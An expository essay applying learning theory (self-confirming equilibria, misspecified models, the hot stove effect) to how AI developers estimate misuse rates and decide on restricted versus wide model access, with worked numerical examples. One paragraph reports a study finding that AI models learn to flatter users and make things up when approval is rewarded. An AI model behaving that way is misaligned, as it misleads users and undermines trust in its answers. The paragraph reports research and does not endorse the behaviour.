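Nash equilibrium extends the second condition to every point in the game, including those that play never reaches. The difference would matter much less if players could see each other's whole strategies after every round, including the responses they never had to use. *Learning and Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009), a survey of research on how players learn, explains that even fairly simple learning rules could then settle only on a Nash equilibrium. Wrong beliefs can last when players see only the moves actually made.

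The definition describes where learning could end up. It best fits learners who take their observations seriously enough that, after many rounds, their beliefs match what they have seen. These learners must also explore little, meaning they rarely choose an option that looks worse now in order to learn about it. Someone so certain that no evidence could change their mind would also be stuck, but stubbornness explains that without a theory of missing feedback.

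Laboratory experiments suggest that ignorance about untried moves costs people money. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. Economists usually discuss the responders, who turn down money because they dislike an unfair offer. Fudenberg and Levine call this a knowing loss, because responders can see what refusing costs them. A proposer who offers more than necessary suffers an unknowing loss, because only a less generous offer would have revealed it. In the experiments they analysed, proposers' unknowing losses were three to five times as large as responders' knowing losses. But the subjects played only ten or so rounds, which gave them little reason to experiment, so these results don't show that such mistakes would persist over years.

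### One developer and two possible worlds

A single decision-maker can get stuck in the same way, with the general public in place of the other players. Suppose a developer thinks a model's misuse rate under wide access is either low or high. Each year the model is open to everyone, the developer gains 10 if the rate is low and loses 40 if it is high. With limited access, the developer gains 2 a year in either case. These figures combine revenue, benefits to users and harm to victims, in whatever unit the developer uses to compare them.

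If the developer gives "high" a probability of *q*, its expected payoff from a year of wide release is

10(1 − *q*) − 40*q* = 10 − 50*q*

Opening the model is better than the certain payoff of 2 only if *q* is below 0.16. Because a bad release loses so much more than a good one gains, the developer has to be more than 84% confident that the rate is low before it opens the model.

A developer that starts at 0.30 expects −5 from wide release, so it restricts access. It then watches its vetted customers for a year. Bayes' rule describes how it should revise its opinion:

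new odds of "high" = old odds × (probability of the year's record if "high" ÷ probability of the same record if "low")

The old odds are 0.30 to 0.70, or about 0.43. If vetted customers behave the same under "high" and "low", every possible record is equally probable under both, so the fraction in brackets is 1 and the odds don't change. The developer's estimate stays at 0.30 however many years pass. If the truth is "low", the developer gives up 8 every year without observing the loss.

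A developer that starts at 0.10 expects 5 from wide release and opens the model. If the truth is "high", it loses 40, learns that it was wrong and goes back to limited access. The four combinations look like this, assuming that one year of wide release settles the question:

| Starting probability of "high" | True rate | Access chosen | Payoff in the first year | Probability of "high" afterwards |
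|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | low | limited | 2 | 0.30 |
| 0.30 | high | limited | 2 | 0.30 |
| 0.10 | low | wide | 10 | 0 |
| 0.10 | high | wide | −40 | 1 |

The top two rows differ only in the true rate. The cautious developer's policy is right in the "high" world and wrong in the "low" world, but the developer has the same evidence for it in both. A self-confirming belief can be true, but the developer's records can't show whether it is.

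The cautious developer thinks there is a 70% chance that the public's misuse rate is low, but it restricts access because a mistake would have serious consequences. The remaining doubt then lasts indefinitely, although the developer could have resolved it by allowing wider access. The trap is therefore easier to fall into than talk of false beliefs suggests, because it requires neither prejudice nor faulty reasoning.

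How long each error lasts determines which is worse. The rash developer ends up 42 worse off than if it had restricted access, but only once. The cautious developer loses 8 a year, or 48 after six years. This comparison holds only if the rash developer can notice the harm and undo the release. If it had published downloadable weights, it could not undo the release after learning it was wrong, and if its detectors missed the misuse, it might never learn that.

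"For ever" also assumes that limited use reveals nothing about the public's misuse rate. To lower its probability of a high rate from 0.30 to 0.16, the developer needs evidence that is 2.25 times as probable if the rate is low as if it is high. Suppose that a month without incident among vetted customers is 10% more probable if the rate is low, perhaps because a few customers resemble the public. Nine such months in a row would be enough. If each quiet month is only 1% more probable, the developer needs 82, or nearly seven years, by which time it will have replaced the model several times.

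### Mistaken action and mistaken inaction

The two developers correspond to two kinds of policy mistake that Fudenberg and Levine compare. One is the subject of the Lucas critique. The economist Robert Lucas argued in the 1970s that a relationship measured under one government policy may not hold under another.

In their example, a peasant can eat his seed corn, which is worth 1 to him, or plant it and harvest 4. A dictator takes 1 when the tax is low and all 4 when it is high. She has promised to set the high tax only in wartime, and there is war half the time. The peasant expects to keep 1.5 on average, so he plants. An econometrician studies the accounts, finds that high taxes bring in 4 and low taxes bring in 1, and recommends high taxes every year. Once the dictator follows this advice, the peasant eats his seed corn and revenue falls to zero.

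The advice was bad, but following it produced the evidence against it, so Fudenberg and Levine expect that the dictator would eventually drop the policy. A developer would make the same mistake if it measured the misuse rate among vetted customers, assumed the rate would stay the same under wide release, and opened the model on that basis. It could then see from the new traffic that its old figure was wrong.

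Mistaken inaction produces no such evidence, and what little evidence there is can be misleading. In another of their examples, an international agency makes countries grant monopolies to foreign investors because it thinks investment would otherwise stop. Occasionally one country refuses. Investors move their money to a neighbour that still offers a monopoly, so the country that refused gets nothing. The agency's statisticians conclude that refusing a monopoly reduces welfare to zero, while granting one appears to yield 3.3. But they have only observed what happens when one country refuses alone. If every country refused, investors would have nowhere better to go, so they would invest anyway, and welfare per country would be 4.

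Something similar could happen with AI. If one developer opened a powerful model while all its competitors kept theirs restricted, people looking for harmful help would turn to the open one. Its misuse rate might then be far higher than if several such models were open, and its competitors would take this as proof that they were right to restrict theirs. No one has shown that this happens, but the competitors would be observing a single release, which is a different situation from everyone releasing.

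Fudenberg and Levine also simulated how quickly a decision-maker recovers from each kind of mistake. An old policy always yields 0, while a new one yields +1 when it succeeds and −1 when it fails, at a rate the decision-maker doesn't know. In the Lucas case, the new policy is worse than the old one but looks better at first, and in the self-confirming case it is better but looks worse. Their score is roughly the share of time the decision-maker spends on the better policy, from 0 (never) to 1 (always), with early periods counting for more.

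Impatient decision-makers, who value next period's payoff at half of today's, scored 0 in the self-confirming cases because they never tried the new policy. They scored only 0.06 and 0.10 in the Lucas cases, because the losses came early, when they counted most. Patient decision-makers, who value next period's payoff at 90% of today's, scored 0.51 when the new policy really paid 0.2 on average and they expected −0.2, compared with 0.39 in the mirror-image Lucas case. But when it paid 0.5 and they expected −0.5, they never tried it and scored 0, compared with 0.48 in its mirror image.

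So mistaken inaction isn't always the worse error. Patient people who are only mildly pessimistic try the new policy and usually discover that it is good, while more pessimistic people never try it. Recovery in the Lucas case is more dependable but can be slow. If an impatient decision-maker's optimism is equivalent to remembering three successes and two failures, it gives up on a policy that always fails after about one failure. If its optimism is equivalent to remembering 30 successes and 20 failures, which is the same average, it needs about ten failures in a row. Similarly, a developer that counted a million harmless conversations with vetted users as evidence about the public would discount a good deal of misuse after a mistaken release before changing its mind.

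In the simulation, the decision-maker can lose at most 1 on each trial and can stop after any of them. A developer that fears a single catastrophic misuse cannot run trials with such small losses, so the simulation makes experimenting look better than it would be for that developer.

### Which false beliefs survive

Fudenberg and Levine think a mistaken belief about how taxes affect investment is more likely to last than a firm's mistaken belief about its prices. They doubt a model proposed by the economist Frank Hahn, in which firms wrongly expect to lose profit whatever change they make, because firms and their competitors change prices all the time and quickly see the results. Investment responds to a tax change only after a long delay, many other things affect it in the meantime, and governments can't experiment as easily as firms.

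A developer can give customers access to AI a few at a time, as a shop can change a price gradually, but it may discover misuse late or not at all.

Even people willing to experiment won't test everything. *Superstition and Rational Learning* examines which false beliefs would survive among patient people who learn correctly from experience.

*Superstition and Rational Learning* (2003), also by Fudenberg and Levine, takes its main example from the Code of Hammurabi. Under one of its laws, a man accused of a crime had to leap into the river. If he drowned, his accuser took his house. If he survived, the accuser was put to death and the accused took the accuser's house. The law makes sense only if the guilty drown more often than the innocent, which they do not. Fudenberg and Levine ask why, if people will believe this, the lawgivers used a river instead of telling them that lightning strikes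 criminals dead, which would have saved the cost of judges and witnesses.

They answer that young people would soon test the belief that lightning strikes criminals. Someone with a long life ahead has good reason to try a crime or two early, since the knowledge will be useful for years. Most of those who tried would not be struck, and people would stop believing it.

The belief about the river is different because two people have to act before anyone can test it. Young criminals who experiment are truthfully accused and thrown in, and enough of them drown for people to learn that crime isn't worth the risk. The false belief is about what would happen if someone accused an innocent man. Only an accuser can test that, and he gets the chance only after a crime, which is rare because the law deters it. If he made a false accusation as an experiment, he might wait most of a lifetime for a chance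 to use what he learned. So even a patient, rational accuser tells the truth and never discovers that the river drowns the innocent as often as the guilty.

Fudenberg and Levine prove a general version of this for a class of games in which each player moves at most once. When people live long and care about the future, they don't keep false beliefs about the direct result of a move they could make at any time, but they can keep false beliefs about a situation that arises only after somebody else departs from normal behaviour.

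A developer's belief about the misuse rate under wide access is like the belief about lightning, because the developer could test it at any time by making the model widely available. Its belief about how fast it could shut out a skilled attacker already using the model for a serious crime is more like the belief about the river, because it can test this properly only when such an attacker appears. By this reasoning, a patient developer should eventually correct the first belief but might never correct the second.

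The comparison is loose, though, because the proof applies in the limit where lives become very long and people become almost indifferent to delay. A developer makes only a handful of major releases before the technology changes, and its competitors and investors may not let it be patient. A developer in that position could keep even a belief like the one about lightning.

Reasoning can sometimes replace the missing experience. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine (1999), in *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, study players who know something about what their opponents want. A player who knows that an opponent would lose by carrying out a threat can dismiss the threat without testing it. In the same way, the agency that insisted on monopolies could have worked out that investors would still make money without them. A developer can reason like this about fraudsters, who want profit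 and will use a model if it is cheaper than their present tools. This is harder with people whose motives are unclear. Dekel and colleagues stop relying on such knowledge once an opponent does something unexpected, because the surprise suggests that the opponent's aims were not what everyone had assumed.

### When the truth is not among the possibilities

The developer in the worked example considered two possible worlds, one of which was the real one. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) studies people who consider only wrong models of the world and come to believe whichever fits the data best. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, a person takes the best actions given their belief, and that belief is whichever of these models best fits the data those actions produce.

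Esponda and Pouzo measure the fit of a model *θ* by

*K*(*σ*, *θ*) = Σₓ *σ*(*x*) · E[ln(*Q*(*Y* | *x*) / *Q*_θ(*Y* | *x*))]

where *σ*(*x*) is how often the person takes action *x*, *Q*(*Y* | *x*) is the true probability of the outcome *Y* after that action, and *Q*_θ(*Y* | *x*) is the probability according to the model. (This version leaves out any private information the person has before acting.) *K* is zero if the model is right about every action the person takes, and it grows as the model's predictions get worse. An action that the person never takes has a weight of zero, so the data place no limit on beliefs about it. This much is the same as in self-confirming equilibrium. Indeed, if the true model is in the set, the best fit has a *K* of zero and any Berk-Nash equilibrium is also a self-confirming one.

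If people don't consider the true model, they can be wrong even about things they see every day. In one of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, an instructor praises good performances and criticises bad ones. The students' results vary purely by chance, so they tend to do better after an unusually bad performance and worse after an unusually good one. The instructor doesn't allow for this, and concludes that criticism helps and praise does harm. She regularly does both and sees what follows each time, but the experience only makes her more critical.

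A developer could make an error like this by assuming that everyone misuses its model at the same rate. Suppose that 90% of conversations come from vetted customers, who misuse the model in 0.1 of every 100,000 conversations, and 10% come from a random sample of the public, who misuse it in 10 of every 100,000. The best-fitting single rate is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 10, or 1.09 per 100,000, which is about eleven times the customers' rate and a ninth of the public's. If the developer raised the public's share of conversations to half, its estimate would rise to 5.05 even though nobody's behaviour had changed.

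Suppose also that this developer opens the model fully whenever its estimate, based on all its data so far, is below 2, and otherwise returns to the mixture of customers and public. It would never settle on either policy. With an estimate of 1.09, it would open the model, misuse by the public would push the estimate above 2, and it would restrict access until the estimate fell below 2 again.

Esponda and Pouzo's monopolist behaves much like this. He can charge 2, at which he would sell 34 units on average, or 10, at which he would sell 2. The demand curves he considers possible do not include the true one. In equilibrium he charges 10 about once in 36 times and expects to sell nearly seven units when he does. He keeps expecting this even though he repeatedly sells an average of two, because every other curve he considers fits his sales as a whole even worse.

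A real company would probably notice the problem, and the theory leaves out people who start to doubt their whole set of models. A developer would surely also think of separating vetted customers from the public. It might more easily overlook something subtle, such as the way jailbreaks spread among users. Unlike an ordinary self-confirming belief, a faulty model can't be corrected by exploration alone. The developer at 0.30 needs to try wide release only once, whereas one with a faulty model could try it repeatedly and misread the results.

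*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses a later extension of Esponda and Pouzo's theory to explain why AI models flatter their users or make things up. On this account, a model that can't distinguish approval from accuracy may learn to agree with people, and the feedback it then receives supports the habit. The paper reports experiments on six families of models, with results that match the theory's predictions. The learner in this work is the AI model, however, so the experiments are not evidence about what developers believe.

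### Similar errors with different cures

Three other errors look much like self-confirming beliefs from the outside, but a developer would need to correct them differently.

A self-fulfilling prophecy makes itself true. Suppose a developer is sure that the public will get around any safeguard, so it spends almost nothing on safeguards for the public version of its model. When it releases that version, people get around the safeguards easily, and the misuse rate is high because of the developer's neglect. More evidence would only support the belief, so the developer needs to change its spending. A self-confirming belief, by contrast, does not change the facts. In the worked example, the public's misuse rate is low throughout, and a year of wide release would show it.

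Confirmation bias is a fault in how people treat evidence they already have. If a developer's reviewers expect misuse, they may read an ambiguous question about network security as an attack when it comes from an anonymous account, and as ordinary work when it comes from a bank. They might judge it more fairly if they couldn't see who sent it. Hiding the sender would not help the developer at 0.30, which already weighs its evidence correctly but has none that is relevant.

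Small-sample error comes from bad luck. If 0.1% of the public would misuse a model and a developer tries it out on 1,000 randomly chosen people, the developer should expect to find one misuser. But about 8% of the time it will find three or more, and three would suggest a rate of 0.3%. A larger trial would correct this error, whereas adding more vetted customers would not correct a self-confirming belief.

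If the developer ends its trial because of those three people and never runs a second, it won't get the data that could correct an estimate skewed by bad luck. Psychologists call this the hot stove effect, the tendency to keep a mistakenly low opinion of an option because one has stopped trying it. Fudenberg and Levine find the same effect in simulations, where some decision-makers try a good policy, fail the first few times and return permanently to the old one.

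## Whether the error runs towards too much or too little caution

The hot stove effect suggests that a developer's lasting errors will be towards too much caution, because a developer whose first trial goes well by luck gives more people access and then discovers that its estimate of misuse was too low. This argument assumes that a developer stops collecting evidence after bad results rather than good ones, and that wide release reveals its mistakes. If either assumption fails, the lasting error can be too little caution.

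### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named the effect after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove will never sit on one again, but won't sit on a cold one either. They offered an alternative to the usual explanations, temperament and culture, for why people and organisations seem to dislike risk and change. They showed that learners who simply repeat what worked will turn against risky and unfamiliar options, because they drop the ones that look bad at first. Learners who adapt slowly or remember imprecisely are less likely to drop a good option after a bad start, but they also stay longer with options that really are bad.

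Suppose many developers have identical models, which 2% of the public would misuse. Each developer runs a pilot with 100 randomly chosen people and catches every misuser. If it finds three or more, it restricts access and learns nothing further about the public. If it finds two or fewer, it opens access to the public and keeps counting misusers.

The average pilot has two misusers, but about 32% of developers see at least three by chance. Their average estimate is 3.66%, and it stays there. The other 68% finish the pilot with an average estimate of 1.21%, which is also wrong, but they keep observing the public until their estimate reaches 2%. The average final estimate is

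0.323 × 3.66% + 0.677 × 2% ≈ 2.54%

At the end of the pilot, the average estimate across all developers was exactly 2%. The bias appeared afterwards, when further data corrected the low estimates but not the high ones. About two-thirds of developers end up with the right estimate, and the rest all overestimate.

A larger pilot nearly removes the problem. With 1,000 users and a threshold of 30 cases, about 2% of developers would restrict access, and the average final estimate would be about 2.02%. But a pilot's reliability depends on the expected number of cases, and serious misuse is rare. If the true rate is 1 per 100,000 conversations, a pilot of 200,000 conversations will contain two cases on average, so it is about as unreliable as a pilot of 100 users with a true rate of 2%.

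### Cutting back is enough

After a bad pilot, a developer may admit people more slowly rather than shut out the public altogether. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that slowing down is enough to produce the bias. In his example, an option pays zero on average, with a standard deviation of 1. A learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the first two results averaged above zero, but only once more if they averaged below. The expected final average is −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end up with an average below zero.

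If the first two results average +1 and ten more follow that are worth zero on average, the expected overall average falls to 2/12, or about 0.17. If the first two average −1 and only one more such result follows, the expected average rises only to −2/3, so most of the effect of the bad start remains.

More generally, let *u* be the option's true average, and suppose that a learner whose first *k* results average *x̄*₁ then takes *n*(*x̄*₁) more. The expected final average is

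*u* + *k* · Cov(*x̄*₁, 1/(*k* + *n*(*x̄*₁)))

If the learner samples more after better results, 1/(*k* + *n*) falls as *x̄*₁ rises. The covariance is then negative and the final average is too low, whatever the distribution of payoffs. Denrell adds that the bias eventually disappears as samples accumulate, though it can be large before then.

In the pilot example, suppose the developers who saw three or more misusers admit another 100 members of the public, and the rest admit another 10,000. The average final estimate is then 2.26%, so about half of the original bias remains.

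The same theorem also works in reverse. If a learner samples more after bad results, its final estimate is too favourable on average. Suppose, with the same pilots and true rate as before, that developers alarmed by their pilots investigate until they know the true rate, while the rest launch the model and stop counting. The alarmed developers reach the true rate of 2%, the others stay at 1.21%, and the average final estimate is 1.46%. This would happen at a company that investigated further after a bad test result but stopped after a good one.

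### Stopping and choosing

A learner who chooses among several options and favours whichever has done well so far will tend to underestimate all of them. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) prove this in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, under two fairly natural conditions on how the learner chooses. In their simplest case, a learner tries each of two options once, then gives a third trial to whichever did better, or to the first if they tie. If both options really succeed half the time, the success rate the learner observes for each is about 44% on average.

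Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, call that result "unfortunately misleading for practitioners" because it covers only an option and a stopping time fixed in advance. People often stop when the results look good, or report the option that came out best, and both habits make the record too favourable. If a learner tries an option that succeeds half the time and stops at the first success, the recorded success rate will average 69%.

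A developer that relies on the best of several test results can badly underestimate its model's misuse rate. Suppose it tests ten versions of a safeguard on 100 people each, and the true misuse rate is 2% for every version. If it picks the version with the fewest cases, the measured rate for that version will average about 0.25%, an eighth of the true rate. Similarly, if ten rival developers pilot equally risky models, the first to open its model is likely to be one whose pilot looked unusually good.

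### What experiments with people found

In the experiment closest to a developer's decision about whom to admit, Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2010), in *Why So Cynical?*, showed people short videos of strangers and asked whether they would trust each one in an economic game. People who find out whether a stranger is honest only by trusting them never learn when they were wrong to refuse. Participants underestimated how trustworthy the strangers were, even when accurate estimates earned them money. They were less cynical if they learned whether every stranger was trustworthy than if they learned this only about the strangers they trusted, or about none.

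Researchers who study gambling choices disagree about how much the hot stove effect explains. The main rival explanation is that people rely on small samples and so overlook an option's rare outcomes. Barron and Erev gave participants a choice for which the two explanations predict different behaviour. One button always paid 3 points, and the other paid 4 points 80% of the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 3.2. People who rely on small samples will mostly have seen 4s, so they should prefer the risky button. People subject to the hot stove effect should abandon it after a zero or two. Participants chose the risky button in 63% of 400 rounds, which suggested that reliance on small samples was the stronger effect.

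Fujikawa (2009), in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, repeated the experiment with 42 students in Kyoto, who chose the risky button only 48% of the time. He concluded that the hot stove effect matters as much as reliance on small samples. Individual students varied widely. Three clicked the risky button exactly once in 400 rounds, as could happen if that click paid nothing, while five chose it more than 90% of the time. Still, Fujikawa inferred the effect by comparing two experiments with different participants, all of whom saw only the payoff of the button they had clicked, whereas a direct test would vary which payoffs people see.

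*Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments* reports a test of that kind, in which an option became better or worse during the task. When people saw only their own payoffs, they chose the better option 44% of the time after an improvement and 67% of the time after a decline. When they also saw what the other option would have paid, the figures were 52% and 64%. The gap fell from 23 percentage points to 12, so missing feedback explains only part of people's slowness to notice an improvement. Biele, Erev and Ert (2009), in *Learning, risk attitude and hot stoves in restless bandit problems*, also studied gambles that changed over time. Contrary to the hot stove effect, their typical participant did not learn to avoid risk. A model based on small samples could describe the results.

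Curiosity may also work against the hot stove effect. Across seven experiments with 540 people, Nasioulas, Potier and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback-induced attitudinal changes in risk preferences*, found that people took more risks when they expected to see the result, even before they had seen any. When they would see only the chosen option's result, curiosity seemed to be the motive. These participants already knew the odds, so the hot stove effect could not occur. But curiosity might lead a developer to retry an option it has dropped.

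The dispute matters for developers because the two explanations predict opposite mistakes about rare harm. A developer subject to the hot stove effect would overreact to a serious case of misuse and restrict the model for too long. One that relied on small samples would conclude from a few quiet months that serious misuse doesn't happen. The experiments support both tendencies, but none involved AI developers. The closest evidence Denrell cites from companies is a study in which Dittmar and Duchin used field data to show that the hot stove effect can explain executives' attitudes to risk.

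### What bias means for a Bayesian

The developers in the pilot example took their results at face value. A more careful developer would know that three misusers among 100 people might be bad luck, and would move its estimate towards what it expected before the pilot. Bayes' rule gives the correct size for this adjustment, which raises the question of whether a developer that uses it would still be biased.

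A Bayesian learner's estimates, averaged over its own prior, are not biased towards too much or too little caution. The learner can't expect its next evidence to raise its estimate, because if it did, it would already have raised it. Denrell proves that the learner's average final belief therefore equals its prior average, whatever rule it uses to decide how much more to sample.

For example, suppose 1,000 developers know that half of their models have a misuse rate of 1% and half have a rate of 3%, but not which is which, so the prior average is 2%. As before, they restrict access after three or more cases of misuse in a pilot of 100, and otherwise continue until they know the true rate.

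| True rate | After the pilot | Number of developers | Average final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | open the model | 460 | 1% |
| 1% | restrict access | 40 | 2.64% |
| 3% | open the model | 210 | 3% |
| 3% | restrict access | 290 | 2.78% |

The average of all 1,000 estimates is 2%. The 40 unlucky developers overestimate by 1.64 percentage points each, and the 290 others that restrict access underestimate by about 0.22 each, so the errors cancel.

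Denrell also proves that most Bayesian learners will "underestimate the random variable they are learning about". The theorem covers normally distributed payoffs and priors, and learners who sample more the better an option looks. It shows that more than half of these learners finish with a belief below the prior average. In his simulations, learners took two samples, then ten more if their belief was positive and one more if it was negative. The share that finished below the prior average was 53.4% when the payoffs had a variance of 1, and 57.7% when they had a variance of 5. Pessimists stop early and stay mildly pessimistic, while optimists continue and some become very optimistic, so the average belief is still correct. The table shows the same pattern, with 540 of the 1,000 developers finishing with a misuse estimate above 2%.

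A learner whose estimate is below the prior average may still be overestimating their own option. Half of Denrell's Bayesian learners overestimate their option and half underestimate it. This is because each learner's final belief is a normal distribution, which gives the true value an even chance of being above the estimate, and that probability is correct if the prior is. In the table, only 40 developers overestimate their own model's misuse rate, while 290 slightly underestimate theirs. These developers are therefore biased in the sense that most of their estimates are on the pessimistic side of the prior average, but not in the sense that their estimates are too pessimistic on average.

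The 40 unlucky developers reason correctly but still restrict a model they would have opened had they known its true rate. Le Mens and Denrell (2011) prove more generally, in *Rational Learning and Information Sampling*, that systematic errors can arise even among people who process their information perfectly and know how they obtained it.

The Bayesian guarantee also depends on the prior being right. Suppose the developers still think the two kinds of model are equally common, but 90% of models really have a rate of 1%. The developers that restrict access would then estimate 2.7% on average, when the true average for their models is 1.9%. Developers that open their models learn the true rates despite the bad prior. If the prior were too optimistic, the developers that restrict access would tend to underestimate. For a new kind of model, nobody has past misuse rates to check a prior against,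 so it is hard to know whether the prior is too pessimistic or too optimistic.

### Mixing vetted users with the public

A developer can become too confident without opening its model to the public if it treats vetted users as a sample of the public. For example, one of the developers whose pilot gave an estimate of 3.66% might restrict access to 10,000 vetted customers and find two misusers among them, a rate of 0.02%. If it combined these customers with the 100 people in its pilot, it would have 5.66 misusers on average among 10,100 users, or about 0.06%. Its estimate would go from nearly twice the true public rate of 2% to about 36 times too low, although it would have learned nothing new about the public.

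Few developers would make so crude a mistake, since they chose the customers themselves. It is more plausible that months without trouble from vetted users would gradually make everyone feel that the model is safe. When the economist Enke studied how people learn from selected information, participants facing a moderately complex problem became absorbed in it and forgot about the selection. Most corrected the error once something drew their attention to it, but seeing that more rational participants disagreed was not enough. This suggests that a developer might benefit more from being asked whom its figures leave out than from hearing that outsiders are more worried.

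If the developer acts on the low estimate and opens the model, it can still discover its mistake, as long as it detects the misuse that follows.

### Releasing widely when harm is hard to see

The hot stove effect leaves only excessive caution uncorrected, because a learner who keeps choosing a bad option finds out that it is bad. The rash developer in the earlier payoff example returned to limited access after one year because it noticed the harm. But with misuse, a developer may carry on for years without noticing the harm.

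Suppose that the developers in the first pilot example have a detector that catches only a quarter of misusers, and that they treat its count as complete. The true misuse rate is still 2%, but they detect misuse by only 0.5% of users. Only 1.4% of the developers find three or more cases in the pilot and restrict access. The rest open the model and settle on an estimate of 0.5%, however many people they watch. The average final estimate is 0.54%, compared with 2.54% when they caught every case.

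In this example, the two errors cancel when the detector catches about 80% of misusers. The average estimate is too high if the detector catches more than that and too low if it catches fewer. The performance of the detectors that Mariaccia and colleagues tested varied widely from one subject to another, so the same company could be too cautious about one kind of misuse and not cautious enough about another.

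A developer can correct for an imperfect detector if it knows how much the detector misses. If it believes that its detector catches half of all misusers when it really catches a quarter, it will settle on 1%. More data will make it surer of that figure without bringing it closer to 2%. (False alarms push the estimate up instead, and can make a safe model look dangerous.)

Delay has a similar effect. If someone uses a model to plan a crime that is discovered two years later, the developer will count the conversation as harmless until then, and may loosen restrictions on the next model as a result.

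### Which direction to expect

When a developer underestimates how often its model fails, wide release usually corrects the estimate, because users want the model to work and often notice when it doesn't. Lasting errors about failures are therefore more likely to run towards too much caution, as when a developer holds a model back after a few bad results in a small trial. Those errors should be modest if the developer's vetted customers do much the same work as the wider public, since the developer can keep learning from them. Too little caution is more likely with failures that users can't recognise, such as a plausible but false answer to a medical question, and with uses that vetted customers seldom bring to the model, such as a personal crisis.

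For misuse, a developer can't rely on complaints, so the direction of its error depends more on its own choices. It will tend to be too cautious if it restricts access because of a handful of cases or an overly pessimistic prior, and then leaves its vetted users' records out of its estimate for the public. It will tend to be too confident if it treats those records as evidence of how the public will behave, launches the best-looking of several versions, or opens a model while relying on a detector that misses more misuse than the developer thinks. The risk of lasting overconfidence is greatest with downloadable weights, because a developer that publishes them has presumably concluded that misuse will be rare enough to accept, and afterwards it has no logs to check that conclusion against.

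## Whether a cautious developer would find out it was wrong

A developer that restricts a safe model could go on thinking it dangerous for years. The argument that this would really happen has four premises:

1. The developer decides who gets access on the basis of what it believes about misuse.
2. The behaviour of the people it admits tells it nothing about how the public would behave.
3. No evidence about the public reaches it from anywhere else.
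4. Trying wider access would cost more than the knowledge is worth.

If all four are true, the developer in the earlier payoff example will never change its 0.30 probability of a high misuse rate. None is quite true, though, and it matters how far each is from the truth.

### When competitors and governments widen access

In that example, the developer chooses limited access, which is worth a guaranteed 2 a year, over wide release, which is worth 10 if the misuse rate is low and −40 if it is high, an expected −5. Now suppose a rival launches a similar product, and the developer would lose customers worth 8 a year by keeping access limited. Limited access is then worth −6, so the developer releases the model widely and learns the true misuse rate, even though its expectations about misuse hadn't changed before the release.

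In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek announced R1, a reasoning model, and published its weights the same day. Commey (2026) argues in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that this put capable reasoning models outside the control of any single American laboratory and shortened any advantage a laboratory could gain by withholding its own. According to Commey, an American national-security memorandum of June 2026 also requires federal agencies to prevent vendors from disabling or materially changing the AI systems that the agencies' missions depend on. A developer that became worried about a model might therefore be unable to withdraw it from those agencies.

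However, this pressure produces lopsided evidence. Competitive pressure is strongest when a developer's rivals already offer something comparable, so the developer tends to open up access to models that are no longer exceptional and learns least about the model it fears most. Government agencies are also not representative of the general public.

A developer may also restrict a model for financial reasons. Commey notes that controlled access protects subscription revenue, usage data and control over the products that others build on the model, whether or not it makes anybody safer. A developer that gives a high misuse rate a probability of 0.10 expects wide release to be worth 5 a year. If exclusivity added 4 a year to the value of limited access, bringing it to 6, the developer would restrict a model that it thought was probably safe and never test that belief, which might well be correct.

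### What vetted customers reveal

Vetted customers will correct most of a developer's false beliefs about ordinary failures if their work resembles the public's. They also give the developer some evidence about misuse, because their work shows what the model can do. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Mozilla used its early access to Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, reportedly about ten times as many as it had found with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. An attacker with the same model could presumably find similar flaws in other software, so the model looks more dangerous in other hands when vetted defenders do well with it.

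This evidence concerns the share of attempts that would succeed. If it persuaded a developer that 10% would succeed rather than 5%, the developer's estimate of the misuse rate would double. Good news from partners can therefore make a cautious developer more cautious, even though the developer would still be guessing the number of attempts, which is the figure it most needs.

A developer can learn a little about attempted misuse by counting applicants with false credentials and intruders who try to take over customers' accounts. But these people are determined enough to try to get past the vetting, and may have little in common with someone who would try a harmful prompt on a free public service. Limited use therefore provides little evidence about how much misuse wide use would bring, so a cautious developer may not find out that its estimate was wrong.

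### Evidence from other models

Developers can also watch what people do with older models, rivals' models and models with downloadable weights. The more alike the models and their users are, the more this evidence should change a developer's mind.

Suppose a rival opens a comparable model to the public and its misuse rate turns out to be low. The developer at 0.30 thinks there is a chance *s* that its own model would have the same result, and that otherwise the rival's experience is irrelevant. Its new probability of a high misuse rate is

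0.30 × (1 − *s*)

The developer opens its model when this probability falls below 0.16, which requires *s* to be greater than about 0.47. The developer can therefore correct its mistake using evidence from a rival if there is roughly an even chance that the result carries over. If the rival's misuse rate is high, the developer's probability rises instead, to 0.65 when *s* is 0.5.

Comparable models now reach the public quickly. Commey reports estimates from the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models perform about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In evaluations during 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. If this continues, the public will be using something about as capable as a restricted model within a year, and the world will have run the experiment that the developer declined to run. (The longer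 tests covered only a handful of simulated networks, and the institute did not publish a breakdown by model for 2025.)

Models that perform equally well on a test may not be equally accessible to everyone, however. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, but recommends running it on at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips used for AI. Few people have that hardware at home, but they may be able to rent a model from someone who does, and renting can be cheap. The institute estimated that a long test run on a simulated network would cost about $85 with Claude Opus and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, at advertised prices.

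Investigators who report little misuse of an open-weight model may have missed most of it, because nobody has a complete record of its use.

By the time evidence about one model arrives, the developer will have a stronger model and be worried about that instead. Each jump in capability makes the old evidence less likely to apply, so a developer might correct its beliefs about every old model and still be wrong about its newest. But it could learn from the pattern of its errors, provided it wrote its predictions down. If it had predicted serious misuse of three models in a row, and the public then used equivalents of all three without the predicted harm, it would have good reason to doubt its prediction about the fourth.

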